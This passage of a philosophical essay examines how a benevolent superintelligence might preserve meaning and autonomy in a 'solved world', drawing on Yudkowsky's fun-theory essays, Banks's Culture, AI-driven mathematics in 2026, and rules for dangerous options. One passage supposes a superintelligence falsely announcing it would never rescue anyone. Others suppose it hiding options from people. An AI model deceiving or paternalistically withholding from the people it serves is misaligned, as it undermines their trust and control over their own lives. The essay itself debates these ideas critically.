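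Yudkowsky expects people to change, so he has to answer the second half of Williams's argument. In *Continuous Improvement*, he writes that he can't imagine being a mind the size of a galaxy, but that he wants to live one more day and will want the same tomorrow. Each stage of a very long life could therefore have good reasons to continue to the next. This answers Williams if wanting each day when it comes is enough, but it doesn't give anyone a reason today to care about the galaxy-sized mind.

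The first half of Williams's argument is weaker, because it assumes that experiences lose their value when they repeat. The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that some pleasures are used up once you have had them, but others are repeatable. Bostrom makes the same point with his remark about the 162,330th cup of tea. Someone who drinks tea this afternoon may want it just as much tomorrow, because thirst and the wish for a break come back. Similarly, a commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* said that eating strawberries every six months may never match the first time but needn't keep getting worse.

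Williams could reply that few people live for pleasures like drinking tea. He distinguished desires about what to have if you are alive from desires that give you a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to finish a book or see your children grow up. Renewable pleasures mostly satisfy the first kind, but they can still greatly reduce how much novelty a designer has to supply. A person who enjoys her meals, walks and friends every day might need a new purpose only once in fifty years, and would use up fun space very slowly.

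How interesting the future seems also depends on how much people know about it. Yudkowsky once objected to a computer game that showed players at the start every ability they could ever acquire. He compared two worlds in which people gain new powers as they get older, one where everybody knows what is coming and one where older people refuse to talk about some of it, so you have to stay alive to find out. He preferred the second because he thought people need a justified expectation of pleasant surprises to stay interested in life. The best justification is having been pleasantly surprised often, but at irregular intervals.

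Most readers who replied preferred the first world, and several game developers told him he was wrong about the game. Players who can't see their options make choices they later regret, and many players enjoy planning a character more than playing it. One reader suggested showing people one or two levels ahead and keeping the rest a mystery. Most of the complaints concern choices that players can't undo, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Surprises that don't depend on earlier decisions don't cause this regret.

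### New to you and new to the world

Even if there is always more to learn, Lederman's worry remains that people will never again be the first to know something. Yudkowsky (2008) had addressed this loss in *Joy in Discovery*, which retells a story about one of the first physicists to realise that stars burn by fusion. When the physicist's girlfriend remarked on how beautiful the stars were, he replied that he was the only man in the world who knew why they shone.

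Yudkowsky offers three explanations for the thrill of being first to discover something. The most charitable is that people rarely struggle for years with a problem whose answer is in the library, and that this struggle brings deeper understanding and greater pleasure when everything fits together. A less charitable one is that people value whatever took them a lot of effort. The least charitable is that they enjoy beating everyone else. If that is the real source, only one person per civilisation can get the thrill from each truth, and Newton's discoveries left much less of it for later physicists.

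He argues that "the joy of finding out" is personal and doesn't depend on being first. Anything you don't understand is still a mystery to you, even if your neighbour understands it perfectly. If the universe is infinite, someone somewhere already knows the answer to any question that has one, so no human has ever been first, and he thinks it would be absurd for this to spoil every discovery ever made.

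A commenter replied that the neighbour, unlike the alien, can tell you the answer. Another had stopped enjoying adventure games for this reason. Players used to spend weeks on a puzzle, but now they get frustrated and look up the solution online. Yudkowsky grants that each discovery offers the joy of telling your civilisation something new only once. He adds that the prospect of this reward may be what keeps someone working on one problem for years. If so, the personal joy of discovery is less secure than he suggests, because fewer people will put in the years of work it comes from if they have no chance of being first.

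### What happened to mathematicians in 2026

Mathematics has now provided a test of this. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. Of the results, 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. Each took an average of three hours of ordinary computing. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an employee of Anthropic working with Anthropic's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem.

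djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, writes that AIs, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. An older estimate, in AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, gave notable conjectures a half-life of about 100 years. At that rate, mathematicians would solve about seven out of a hundred in a decade. OpenAI's full solutions, announced on a single day, cover about 234 of the 4,000 problems it tried, or nearly 6%. The comparison is rough, because the two lists contain different problems.

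Professional Go players went through something similar when a machine beat them, but djbinder points out that they can still compete with one another. Once a theorem is proved, mathematicians can still treat it as a game by refusing to look at the proof, as Suits's Seeker would, but they can't make the problem open again.

Many of them took the news hard. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected responses in the first few days. Xiaolei Wu looked at the section on group theory and found almost all the major open problems in the field. Nicholas Williams wrote that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be. But to him it felt like the end of an era in which solving problems set them apart, which was sad for those who like solving them. Henry Wilton described open problems as a resource the community had built up over decades or even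 centuries, which gave it long-term goals and a way to measure progress.

Wilton's point is easier to see if you think of fun space as shared between minds. Thousands of people can be interested in the same unsolved problem and care who solves it. A machine can supply any number of new puzzles, but not one that people have already cared about for a century.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz's reaction fits Yudkowsky's view better. She had worked towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of finding approximate answers efficiently, for as long as her husband, Scott Aaronson, had known her. It was one of the problems that OpenAI's model solved. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that she found the paper impossible to read without AI help and its central construction bizarre. She still thinks there may be a proof using a more natural construction,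 and told him that "there's a lot for us to learn from the aliens". She now knows that the conjecture is true, but much of the reason is still a mystery to her in Yudkowsky's sense.

Some mathematicians have long said that the point of mathematics is understanding. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. On this view, hundreds of proofs that hardly anyone understands yet are a huge new supply of things to learn. dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, holds that doing mathematics must at least include understanding it, which limits how fast a person can go, however good the AI is. But many new results need not produce understanding. Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, tells a story in which AI becomes far better than humans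 at mathematics and progress stalls anyway, though he says it is not a prediction.

In *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, Hampshire (2026), an aspiring mathematician, describes the developments in the field as a spiritual crisis. Hampshire finds no comfort in the thought that people can still write proofs for fun "in our old-fashioned inefficient way", and calls it a way of coping. Part of the trouble is that mathematicians earn their living by proving theorems for universities, which would no longer matter in a solved world. Henry Bradford raises a problem in *Proofs and Prompts* that might remain. He fears that bright young people will no longer have enough incentive to spend the years it takes to become good at mathematics. Even if nobody needed a salary, a student would have to want the understanding enough to do all that work without any hope of adding to what the world knows.

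These are early reactions from people whose careers were at stake, so they are weak evidence of how mathematicians will feel in twenty years. But they count against the idea that being first mattered only for status. Nicholas Williams misses solving problems and Wilton misses having shared goals, and someone could miss both without caring who got the credit. Roman Sauer was stunned to find one of his favourite tricks in the solutions to two very different problems, and concluded that mathematicians must radically expand their idea of what they do.

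One response would be to leave some problems for people to solve. Aaronson calls the demand that "no one should spoil our fun" untenable. He argues that it offers the public nothing, that anyone is entitled to try to solve a mathematical problem, and that nobody could enforce a ban once every subscriber has access to AI that can solve such problems. His first and last reasons are convincing now but would be much weaker in a solved world, where no patient would be waiting for a cure that depended on a theorem, and a superintelligence that already had the proof could withhold it until someone asked.

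## How much a superintelligence should help

A superintelligence would have to decide how much to help people. It might keep a proof to itself until someone asks, for example, and it would face the same decision over every failing business, lost child and unhappy marriage. If it wants what is good for people, it has an obvious reason to step in each time. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky argues that always stepping in could leave people worse off even if the superintelligence never made a mistake.

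Yudkowsky describes living by your own strength as steering your future towards what you want, while partly understanding how your actions affect what happens. A helper also steers your future, in roughly the same direction. A superintelligence might leave you nothing to do, whereas human helpers leave plenty, because no friend or parent can predict the future or spot every opportunity you could have used yourself.

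### How help can do harm

Help can be so strong that your choices stop mattering, or seem so reliable that you stop trying. The second problem already exists in rich families, where a child with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund has plenty she could do but may not have a strong enough reason to do it. Yudkowsky notes that some of these children turn out fine and that genes play a part. The first problem would affect even determined people, because they couldn't change an outcome that a machine had already settled.

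Because complacency depends on what people believe, a superintelligence could try to prevent it by falsely announcing that it would never rescue anyone, then step in when things got bad. Yudkowsky notes that this didn't work very well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, two former heads of the US central bank. A superintelligence might lie better, but he objects that people want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do.

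In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether someone could be in the same brain state in two situations but have more fun in one of them. Yudkowsky said yes, because by "fun" he means what is worth having, not a feeling. People who think only experience matters will disagree, and will see nothing wrong with a secret safety net. But even they should worry about the secret getting out, because one publicized rescue would make everyone else doubt that their own risks were real.

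### The $250 gift

In Yudkowsky's main example, a machine predicts that you will earn $999,750 if it leaves you alone, but its goal is for you to have at least $1,000,000. It gives you $250, and you go on to earn $999,750 as you would have anyway.

You could say that you made 99.975% of the money yourself, or that your work made no difference to the total, because if you had been going to do nothing, the machine would have predicted that and given you the whole million.

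The two views differ on what would have happened if you had been idle. On the first view, the gift would still have been $250, because the machine had already paid it and left. On the second, the gift could have been different, because the machine chose the amount by predicting what you would do. Yudkowsky links this to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor that is almost never wrong. The predictor offers you a closed box and an open one that holds a thousand dollars. It has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take only that box. People who take only the closed box reason that the prediction almost certainly matches their choice, even though the money is already in place. The second view likewise links the $250 to what you choose, even though the machine has already paid it.

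The table follows the second view and compares what you end up with under five policies.

| The machine's policy | If you work | If you do nothing | Difference your work makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give nothing | $999,750 | $0 | $999,750 |
| Give $250, whatever you do | $1,000,000 | $250 | $999,750 |
| Give whatever brings you up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Give $1,000,000, whatever you do | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |
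| Give whatever brings you to exactly $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 | $0 |

Suppose someone earns $999,750 by working. A machine that always gives $250 and a machine that tops her up to $1 million would both give her $250, so she couldn't tell from her bank balance which one she had. But her work adds $999,750 to her wealth with the first machine and nothing with the second. Philosophers would say that her total counterfactually depends on her work only with the first machine, because only then would it have been different if she had chosen not to work.

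This is why a gift of a million dollars can constrain you less than a gift of $250. If the machine pays the million regardless, every dollar you earn adds to your total. As Yudkowsky puts it, the more generous machine "helped you more, but it constrained your destiny less". It constrains you less because its gift doesn't depend on what you earn, not because the gift is larger. A machine that gives you a million because it wants you to have exactly $1,999,750 controls your total just as tightly as the one that tops you up.

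Top-ups do much less harm when the target is low. Suppose the machine guarantees everyone $50,000. You would still have $999,750 if you worked and $50,000 if you didn't, so working would gain you $949,750. You could also never become destitute. The machine in Yudkowsky's example does so much damage because its target is just above what you would have earned.

Yudkowsky admits that this preference is a bit scary. It seems to require the machine to care about how it reaches its decisions as well as what it does, since the same $250 would be harmless if it were all the machine could give. He replies that people care about both in this case, and that a friendly machine has to respect that. A commenter suggested a simpler account, that what matters is what the machine would have done if you had worked more or less. This is an improvement, because a machine can announce a policy in advance, and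 people can plan around it without knowing how the machine thinks.

Another commenter pointed out that your choice still matters a great deal even with the top-up, because you either get a pittance and go on to earn a fortune, or get a fortune and live in idleness. A woman who wanted to build a company has still built one, so she keeps what Hurka would call her achievement. The loss is worse when people want to learn something from the result. If a machine made sure that every novel sold a million copies, a novelist would still have written her book, but she would never find out whether anyone would have bought it without the machine.

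### A world with better rules

Yudkowsky's remedy is to improve the rules of the world and then leave individual lives alone. The rules would be stable, the same for everyone and simple enough to understand and use. He expects people to pray to anything that resembles a god, since they pray even when there may be no god to hear them. But nobody prays to gravity to spare their aeroplane. Gravity is the same whatever people need, so engineers learn how it works and build aeroplanes that fly.

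The idea comes from *stare decisis*, the legal principle that courts must follow earlier decisions. Yudkowsky had assumed the principle was about respect for the past, which he disliked after an Orthodox Jewish education that treated medieval rabbis as always wiser than modern ones. He also objected that engineers don't have to copy old bridges. He changed his mind when he learned the usual reason for the principle, which is that people can't make contracts or plans unless they can predict how courts will rule. On this account, the law is there to give people a predictable setting in which to improve their own futures, not to make the world perfect.

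A commenter added that judges who know their decision will bind later courts have a reason to look for a good rule instead of favouring the party they feel sorry for. If a superintelligence made exceptions for people it felt sorry for, everyone would have a reason to appear pitiable.

Another commenter compared the proposal to welfare payments. They would much rather have fixed benefits, such as a set amount per week for a set number of weeks, than have an official decide how much each person deserves or whether the money would make them lazy. Someone else proposed an unconditional income for all, which works like the fixed gift in the table because people keep whatever else they earn.

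A designer needs stable rules that also leave people something to do and let the results vary with how well they do it. A rule that the machine tops everyone up to a million dollars would be stable and easy for anyone to understand, but it would make most people's work irrelevant to their wealth. The equally stable and simple rule that the machine does whatever people ask would remove most reasons to work at all.

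Stable rules can also be bad, and a critic of the legal analogy complained that a consistent system keeps repeating its mistakes. A superintelligence would make fewer mistakes than a legislature, but people might come to want different rules. The superintelligence could announce a change years ahead and apply it to everyone at once, which would keep most of the benefit of predictability. Yudkowsky claims only that any alternative should be at least as good as his remedy, not that his remedy is the best possible.

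### Whether people could understand the rules

Unlike gravity, rules that protect people have to treat people differently from objects. If nobody could die by accident, something would have to distinguish accidents from murders and suicides, and fatal falls from daring jumps. A commenter on *Free to Optimize* argued that the rules people want may be so complex that applying them effectively requires intelligence. People would then live under the control of an alien mind, even if it was a fairly friendly one. The commenter thought it might be better for this mind to seem like a person, because humans are good at predicting other people.

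Yudkowsky replied that a judge's thinking is far more complicated than the equations of electromagnetism, yet most people find judges easier to predict because judges think much as they do. He added that a rule can be easy to understand even if the process that produced it isn't. A machine that understood humans could make comprehensibility one of its aims.

He is right about the general rule, since even a child can understand that nobody dies by accident. Borderline cases are harder. A climber who takes off his rope needs to know whether the machine will catch him, and a short rule may not make that clear.

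Existing law has the same problem. Yudkowsky complained that no one can know all the regulations any more, let alone plan around them. One commenter thought the best possible tax code would take about a page, but others answered that just defining income or a charity would take much longer. Another argued that a law can't be both unambiguous and simple enough for an ordinary reader. Yudkowsky suggested a constitutional requirement that one person be able to read the entire law in a month while sleeping eight hours a night. At 250 words a minute for sixteen hours a day, that would still allow about seven million words, more than anyone could remember.

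In a solved world, the climber could ask a machine how the rules applied to his climb before he set off. This would deal with most borderline cases without interference, because the machine would only explain the world. But the climber would then depend on a machine to understand the rules, which is part of what Yudkowsky wanted to avoid.

### Strength of your own

If a machine did everything you asked and nothing else, your future would depend on your choices much more than it does now. But you would contribute only the wishes, and after a thousand of them you would be no more capable than before.

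Yudkowsky discussed this kind of loss in *Living By Your Own Strength* (2008). According to LessWrong's summary, hunter-gatherers strung their own bows, wove their own baskets and whittled their own flutes, while people today rely on many tools that they don't understand and couldn't make. Civilisation currently depends on this specialisation, but people with power to spare could start to reverse the trend and treat life as a way of acquiring new strengths. *31 Laws of Fun* adds that people in a good future should appear more formidable than people today, and that Utopia should not just give them more buttons that do things they don't understand.

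One reader doubted that our ancestors lived by their own strength, since men, women, children and slaves already divided the work. Another argued that a team of specialists would solve a mysterious crime much faster than one person, and asked whether you would really want to make your own tools when you could buy them from an expert and get on with your life.

Speed would matter little in a solved world, where machines could solve a crime faster than any team. The question of whether people should understand their tools is harder to dismiss. A violinist who had to make her own strings would have less time to play, and she might not care how they are made. Requiring her to understand every tool would be too strict, since she mainly needs the machines to leave the playing to her.

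A superintelligence could make people more capable by teaching them as a violin teacher does. The teacher gives a pupil a great deal of help without playing the piece for her, and if the teaching goes well, the pupil needs less help each year. People taught this way would have to put up with doing things badly for a while.

### The Culture and its Minds

Even a perfect superintelligence could overshadow the people it helps. The usual example is the Culture, the society in a series of novels that the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987. Banks's *A few notes on The Culture* describes thirty trillion people scattered through the galaxy, without money or compulsory work. They are free from disease, usually live for 350 to 400 years and can release mood-altering drugs from their own glands at will. Superintelligent AIs called Minds run the starships and often the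 enormous artificial habitats where most people live.

In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky criticises the Culture because its citizens can ask a Mind for whatever they want, and the Mind never tells them to work it out for themselves. The citizens have little use for strength of their own and don't seem to get more intelligent with age.

Yudkowsky's main objection is to the presence of the Minds, which he compares to Aslan in C. S. Lewis's Narnia. Four children fight the White Witch, but the lion Aslan had gathered an army before they arrived, and he defeats her himself. Yudkowsky thinks the children could have led the army and concludes that "this story has an extra lion". The Minds would overshadow the Culture's citizens in the same way, even if they never meddled in anyone's life.

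Yudkowsky asks whether you would rather have the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds in the leading role. An imaginary opponent objects that the wealth depends on the Minds. Yudkowsky replies that the opponent has then admitted that the Minds are a drawback, accepted for the sake of the wealth. The reply is fair, but people might reasonably think the benefits outweigh the drawback, and some would enjoy the company of a Mind more than they disliked being outclassed by it.

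Yudkowsky would try to avoid this drawback by first building a superintelligence that isn't conscious. People could then become more intelligent at a comfortable pace, perhaps growing into Minds themselves, and decide later whether to create any new Minds. He thinks it would be wrong for one person to make that decision for everyone, because nobody can undo the creation of a new kind of conscious being.

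A commenter objected to this plan because, among six billion people, somebody would want to grow up really fast, and she would then overshadow the others just as a machine would. To prevent this, the designer would need to limit how fast people could become more intelligent. Such a limit would interfere with her life more than a Mind that only offered advice, so preventing large gaps in intelligence also takes away some freedom.

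Banks's descriptions support much of the complaint. He writes that starships don't need humans to run them, and that the humans on board rank "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". They can vote for a detour to watch a supernova, and even the most arrogant ship will at least pretend to listen. Fetlińska's *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* quotes the critic David Pattie's remark that the human characters in the novel *Excession* are subsidiary to a plot that the Minds play out "over their heads".

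Banks also agrees that people hate to feel useless. The Culture's answer is Contact, a branch that studies less advanced civilisations and sometimes intervenes in their history. Contact is only a small part of the Culture, but Banks says its good works let everyone else feel "vicariously useful". Yudkowsky objects that the Minds could do this work better and faster, and that a society which justifies itself by rescuing people will have no purpose once there is no one left to rescue. If life in the Culture needs such an excuse, he thinks the Culture should change it.

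### What can be said for the Culture

In interviews with Roberts (2014), Banks said that people in the Culture make art because they enjoy it and find it fulfilling, not to prove their brilliance, since they know that almost any Mind could do it better. This is close to Danaher's cabinetmaker, who can take as long as she likes over a drawer. Banks also said that humans who supervise the machines find the work rewarding, like a well-designed game. In his notes, he explains that the Culture can adjust the amount of supervision to how much people want to do. Such work, like golf, still won't help someone who wants to be needed.

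A commenter on *Amputation of Destiny* argued that human work would still be useful to Minds, for the same reason that a country can gain by trading with one that is worse at making everything. Another gave an example in which a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, and a human can make one of either. The Mind gives up two gadgets for each widget it makes, so if a human makes one widget, the Mind can make two more gadgets. This increases the Mind's output of gadgets by only a thousandth. Even this gain vanishes if the human and the Mind compete for the same materials, because the Mind would make far more from them.

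The Culture does better on freedom. Banks insists that nothing in it is compulsory. Citizens can choose biological immortality or have their personalities copied into AIs, but most choose to die after about four hundred years. Anyone can call a vote on any issue or leave, although those who leave lose access to the Culture's technology. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* describes this philosophy as liberalism "writ not just large but as large as possible", made possible by the Minds.

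The Minds may also be necessary to protect that freedom. One commenter argued that some people will always try to overturn a society that benefits everyone in order to benefit themselves, so a human society needs something like the Minds to guard it. This is a serious objection to removing them, because a world with no powerful guardian is vulnerable to the first person who builds a powerful weapon.

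But a guardian can protect people without being a brilliant conversationalist or running everyone's transport. The Culture takes this more modest approach with murderers, offering them psychiatric treatment and assigning each a slap-drone, a machine that follows them for life and makes sure they never kill again. This is much like one of Yudkowsky's rules, since everyone knows what will happen to a murderer and the drone leaves everybody else alone. For lesser offences, the Culture relies on manners instead of laws, and people who behave badly stop getting invited to parties, which most humans can predict without legal advice.

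### Tools, rules and who decides

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) recommend keeping AI in a supporting role long before anyone builds a solved world. They would give "tool-like autonomy-enhancing systems" priority over agentic AI, which can act without human intervention. They also want to replace optimising, which seeks the best possible result, with satisficing, which stops at one that is good enough. They mainly worry that an economy devoted to endless growth would train AI to pursue growth at humanity's expense. Yudkowsky addresses a different stage of the same problem, assuming that the machine already wants what is good for people and asking how it should hold back.

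Satisficing would not be enough to protect people's control over their lives. The machine that tops you up to a million dollars is a satisficer, because it stops once you have enough. Preferring tools would not be enough either, because a machine that grants wishes acts only on instructions, as a tool does, but leaves the user nothing to do. The important part of the recommendation is therefore that the tools should enhance autonomy, as a bicycle does by helping its rider go further under her own power, rather than replace her effort as a taxi does.

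Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* argues that people would find it difficult to give a superintelligent AI sensible instructions, even if it were willing to obey. If so, people who gave it orders every day would have many chances to ask for something they didn't understand. Stable rules would reduce the number of instructions, but whoever chose the rules would have to get them right.

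In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky pictures a superintelligence that sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background and vanishes when nobody needs it. He admits that he is strongly individualistic and that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better and acted on his behalf. He therefore refuses to program this picture into a machine. He wants the machine to work out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection and do that, even if that means more help than he would like.

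Hanson objected that this would still put the world under the control of a machine whose values Yudkowsky had chosen, even if he chose a procedure for consulting everyone. He said many people would regard the attempt as an act of war. Yudkowsky replied that someone who divides a pie equally isn't behaving like someone who takes it all, even though both are doing what they want. This defends his motives well, but other people would still have no say in whether he should be the one to divide the pie.

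A person may have conflicting wishes about how much help they want. One commenter on *Free to Optimize* said they would lose all motivation to work if they knew the rules had made life easier than living independently. They also wanted to be able to leave occasionally to rest somewhere easier, and wondered whether the superintelligence could also challenge them directly, as a good parent would.

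## Shortcuts, real danger and places with different rules

An easier place to rest can change a harder place even for people who never use the easier one. If you are halfway up a mountain and know that one word would put you in a warm bed, then every time your feet hurt you have to decide not to say it. *Harmful Options* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that an option can do harm even if nobody takes it.

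### Shortcuts that nobody takes

In theory, an ideally rational person never loses by having more options, because someone who is doing X and hears of a worse alternative can keep doing X. Real minds, however, have to spend effort comparing options. Yudkowsky remarks that a one-line program could be unbeatable at chess if its only legal move were the winning one.

People also dwell on what they turn down. In various experiments, a loss hurt about 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleased. Yudkowsky infers that a diner who can have only one dessert will probably be happier choosing from two than from fourteen, because she gives up one dessert instead of thirteen. The ratio can't apply quite this simply, because if giving up a dessert hurt twice as much as eating one pleased her, even the menu of two would leave her worse off than no dessert.

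Some of the other evidence now looks weaker. Yudkowsky recalls an experiment in which people who refused a cookie did worse on later mental tests. But *In Defense of Individualist Culture* points out that the theory that willpower is depleted by use failed to replicate. A commenter on *Harmful Options* also linked to research that found no significant effect from offering people more choices.

Yudkowsky's best example is a hypothetical computer game in which every level has a side corridor that bypasses the enemies and gives you all the items and experience you could have earned by fighting. You can always see it out of the corner of your eye. You bought the game for the fighting, so you never use the corridor, but each time you shoot an alien you know that you didn't have to.

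Players have noticed something similar in real games. One commenter was frustrated by *Deus Ex: Human Revolution*, where ventilation shafts lead round almost every obstacle. Another finds the harder settings in *Skyrim* more satisfying overall but, because players can change the difficulty at any time, feels tempted to lower it after every tough battle. So a shortcut can spoil part of a challenge and still leave the rest worth having.

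Having a shortcut available seems to do less harm on Everest. Alexander's *Book Review* says that people can already hire a helicopter to the summit, but that this doesn't matter because everyone knows it's cheating. The difference may be that a climber decides against the helicopter once, at home, whereas the player has to decide against the corridor at every step, which makes Suits's lusory attitude harder to keep up.

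In a solved world, nearly every activity would have a shortcut, because a machine could finish almost any task on request. Yudkowsky imagines a Devil who makes someone miserable by offering wishes they never accept, and a helpful superintelligence could do the same by accident. To avoid this, it could ask people how much help they want before they start something, and then make no further offers.

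Refusing an option can also affect other people. *Choices Are Really Bad* observes that if you don't want to go to a party, you would much rather not be invited than have to say no. Similarly, if every family could have a perfect robot nanny, parents who raised their daughter themselves might have to explain to her why they turned it down.

### Temptations and locks

Other options are dangerous because people might accept them. Yudkowsky's companion essay *Devil's Offers* takes its example from Wright's Golden Oecumene. A young man called Phaethon gains command of a superintelligent machine on the day he comes of age. His father warns him that he will have godlike powers but ordinary human passions, in a society whose first law permits every peaceful activity. Phaethon replies that he can't be free to succeed without being free to make mistakes. His father thinks "mistake" is too simple a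 word, because a person could destroy his own memory or judgement in one rash moment, and nobody would have the right to cure him against his will.

Long lives make the danger much worse because a single lapse is enough. Someone with a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving in each year would have a 90% chance of holding out for a century, a 37% chance of holding out for a thousand years, and less than a one-in-20,000 chance of holding out for ten thousand years.

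Yudkowsky's remedy, in the words of *31 Laws of Fun*, is that "dangerous options need correspondingly difficult locks". Nobody could buy a brain-editing kit at the supermarket or ask a machine to do the editing. Anyone who wanted to alter their own brain would first have to learn neuroscience. For more dangerous changes they would also have to do their own engineering, and for the most dangerous they would have to make the scientific discoveries themselves, perhaps in a world that banned the relevant textbooks. People could still ruin themselves, but Yudkowsky hopes that anyone clever enough to do it unaided would be clever enough to avoid it.

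This is optimistic, since a chemist can know exactly what a drug does to the brain and still become addicted to it. But the lock would also protect people by delaying them, because a moment of weakness rarely lasts through ten years of study. If most of the benefit comes from the delay, a designer could make everyone wait ten years instead. That would be fairer to people who struggle to learn neuroscience, and it wouldn't require banning textbooks.

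A lock is also of little use if one person can open it for everybody. Unless such sales were banned, someone who had worked out how to stimulate the brain's pleasure centres could sell the method to a neighbour who had studied nothing. Yudkowsky regards this kind of sale as falling between using a power you developed yourself and accepting one from a superintelligence, and he doesn't decide whether to ban it.

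### The charge of paternalism

A liberal will reply that adults should decide what is good for them, and that a machine that hides options from them treats them like children. The psychologist Barry Schwartz argued that too much choice makes people anxious and dissatisfied. In response, Econlib (2004), an economics website, asked which choices he would eliminate to make people happier. It's a good question, because somebody will want to keep almost any choice that someone else proposes to eliminate.

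Yudkowsky largely agrees where humans are concerned. In the comments on *Harmful Options*, he wrote that adults are very rarely justified in removing the choices of other adults who haven't chosen to trust them. He made an exception for parents, because they know far more than their children, want what is best for them and can draw on humanity's long experience of raising children. A friendly superintelligence would also know more than the people it looked after and, by assumption, care about them. But nobody has any experience of living under one, which is a reason for it to withhold very few options at first, such as those most likely to destroy a person's ability to choose.

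He also separates withholding a power from forbidding it. Gravity keeps you on the ground without your consent, he argues, yet nobody calls it a tyrant. You can still build a spaceship if you study and work hard enough, and the world would be more dangerous if your six-year-old could build one in an hour from string and cardboard. This comparison leaves out the main reason people resent tyrants, which is that a tyrant could have decided differently. Nobody chose the strength of gravity, but a superintelligence that could give you a spaceship and doesn't has made a decision about your life, and you can reasonably ask it why.

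People could also hide options from themselves. Before a climb, you could tell the machine to ignore you until you return to base camp, much as some gamblers ask casinos to turn them away. You made the decision, so this isn't paternalism. But it won't protect a newcomer who doesn't recognise a danger, and the machine still has to decide what to show people who haven't asked for anything. If an option could destroy someone's mind, not mentioning it unless they ask would be safer.

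### How much failure should hurt

Some people will choose badly or be careless whatever options they have, and the designer must decide what happens to them. Yudkowsky proposes that a lapse of attention should cause a blister, not a lifelong injury. His proposal responds to an imbalance between pain and pleasure in the present world. *31 Laws of Fun* observes that an unskilled torturer with simple tools can cause pain in thirty seconds that is more intense than the pleasure an extremely skilled lover can cause in thirty minutes. The proposal would also eliminate pain that destroys people's minds and make pleasure much more plentiful.

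Smaller penalties can still give people enough reason to be careful. Suppose checking your rope takes a minute and prevents a fall once in a thousand climbs. The check is worth making if you would lose more than a thousand minutes, or about seventeen hours, to a fall. In general, a precaution that takes time *c* and lowers the chance of an accident by *p* is worth taking when you would lose more than *c*/*p* to the accident. A blister might not be enough to make you check the rope, but a broken leg that took a week to heal would be, so the threat of paralysis or death is far greater than it needs to be.

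Proportionate penalties seem to conflict with Yudkowsky's wish for stable rules that are the same for everyone, since gravity acts the same on a careless climber and a reckless one. The easiest solution is to keep gravity as it is and change how people heal. If every broken spine mended within a month, no one would have to judge how much each climber was to blame.

Pearce would abolish pain altogether. If a drop in happiness can teach you not to touch a stove, the pain of a burn only adds suffering, and anyone who wants to keep it has to explain what it is for. The claim that challenges need pain doesn't justify all pain, because pain also affects people who aren't attempting a challenge, such as a toddler who touches a stove. The case for abolishing this kind of involuntary pain is very strong.

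Some people want certain pains, though. A marathon runner may be proud of finishing because the last few miles hurt and she kept going. A designer could abolish pain by default and let her bring it back for the race. But if she could switch it off again at mile twenty, she would be tempted to, as the player is tempted by the corridor, so she might prefer to leave the switch at home. The worst she could expect is a few hours of pain, so her decision is much less serious than leaving all help behind would be for someone who could die.

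### The climber who calls for help

Some people would say climbing Everest doesn't count unless it could kill them. Bostrom suggests utopia-free zones for them, without the technology that protects everyone elsewhere, so people there can die. Alexander likes this idea more than anything else in the book, but complains that Bostrom mentions it almost in passing. He asks what should happen if a climber enters a zone, falls into a crevasse and, dying, shouts that she regrets her choice and wants someone to save her.

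She was calm and had time to think when she chose to enter and face real danger. In the crevasse she is terrified, and terror usually makes a decision less trustworthy. But she now knows what dying there is like, which she could only imagine before, and wanting to live isn't a sign of confusion. Neither decision clearly overrides the other, so she needs to know before she enters which one the machines will follow.

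The table compares four rules using invented figures. Suppose 1,000 people apply to climb. Of every 1,000 who climb, 4 die instantly in falls and 16 more are badly hurt and will die unless someone rescues them.

| Rule | Deaths | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Safe word: machines rescue her as soon as she says it | 4 | She knows that she can end most of the danger at any time |
| Binding waiver: nobody rescues her, whatever she says | 20 | None, if she believes it |
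| Waiver after a cooling-off period: she waits a year before she can sign, and half the applicants withdraw | 10 | None on the mountain |
| Cooling-off period after the call: machines rescue her if she still wants it six hours later, but half the injured die first | 12 | She knows that help will come if she can last six hours |

The safe word saves the most lives, but like the corridor, it is always available. Climbers today have a weaker version, since they can radio for help but a storm may keep rescuers away. A designer could imitate this by leaving rescue to human volunteers on foot. The volunteers would sometimes arrive too late, so the danger would be partly real, and they would be doing something another person badly needed. But more people would die than with a perfect safe word, possibly including rescuers.

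A binding waiver makes a climb feel dangerous only if climbers believe that a benevolent superintelligence would let someone die whom it could save. Many might not believe this, and to them the climb would feel no more dangerous than one with a safe word, even though it could kill them. To convince them, the designer might have to keep every machine that could help too far away to arrive in time.

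A year's wait before signing doesn't affect the climb itself, and it stops people who applied on impulse or during a bad month. But it doesn't help a determined climber who changes her mind only in the crevasse. A delay after she calls could help distinguish panic from a settled wish to live, but it is hard to see why she should have to prove that wish while she is freezing to death.

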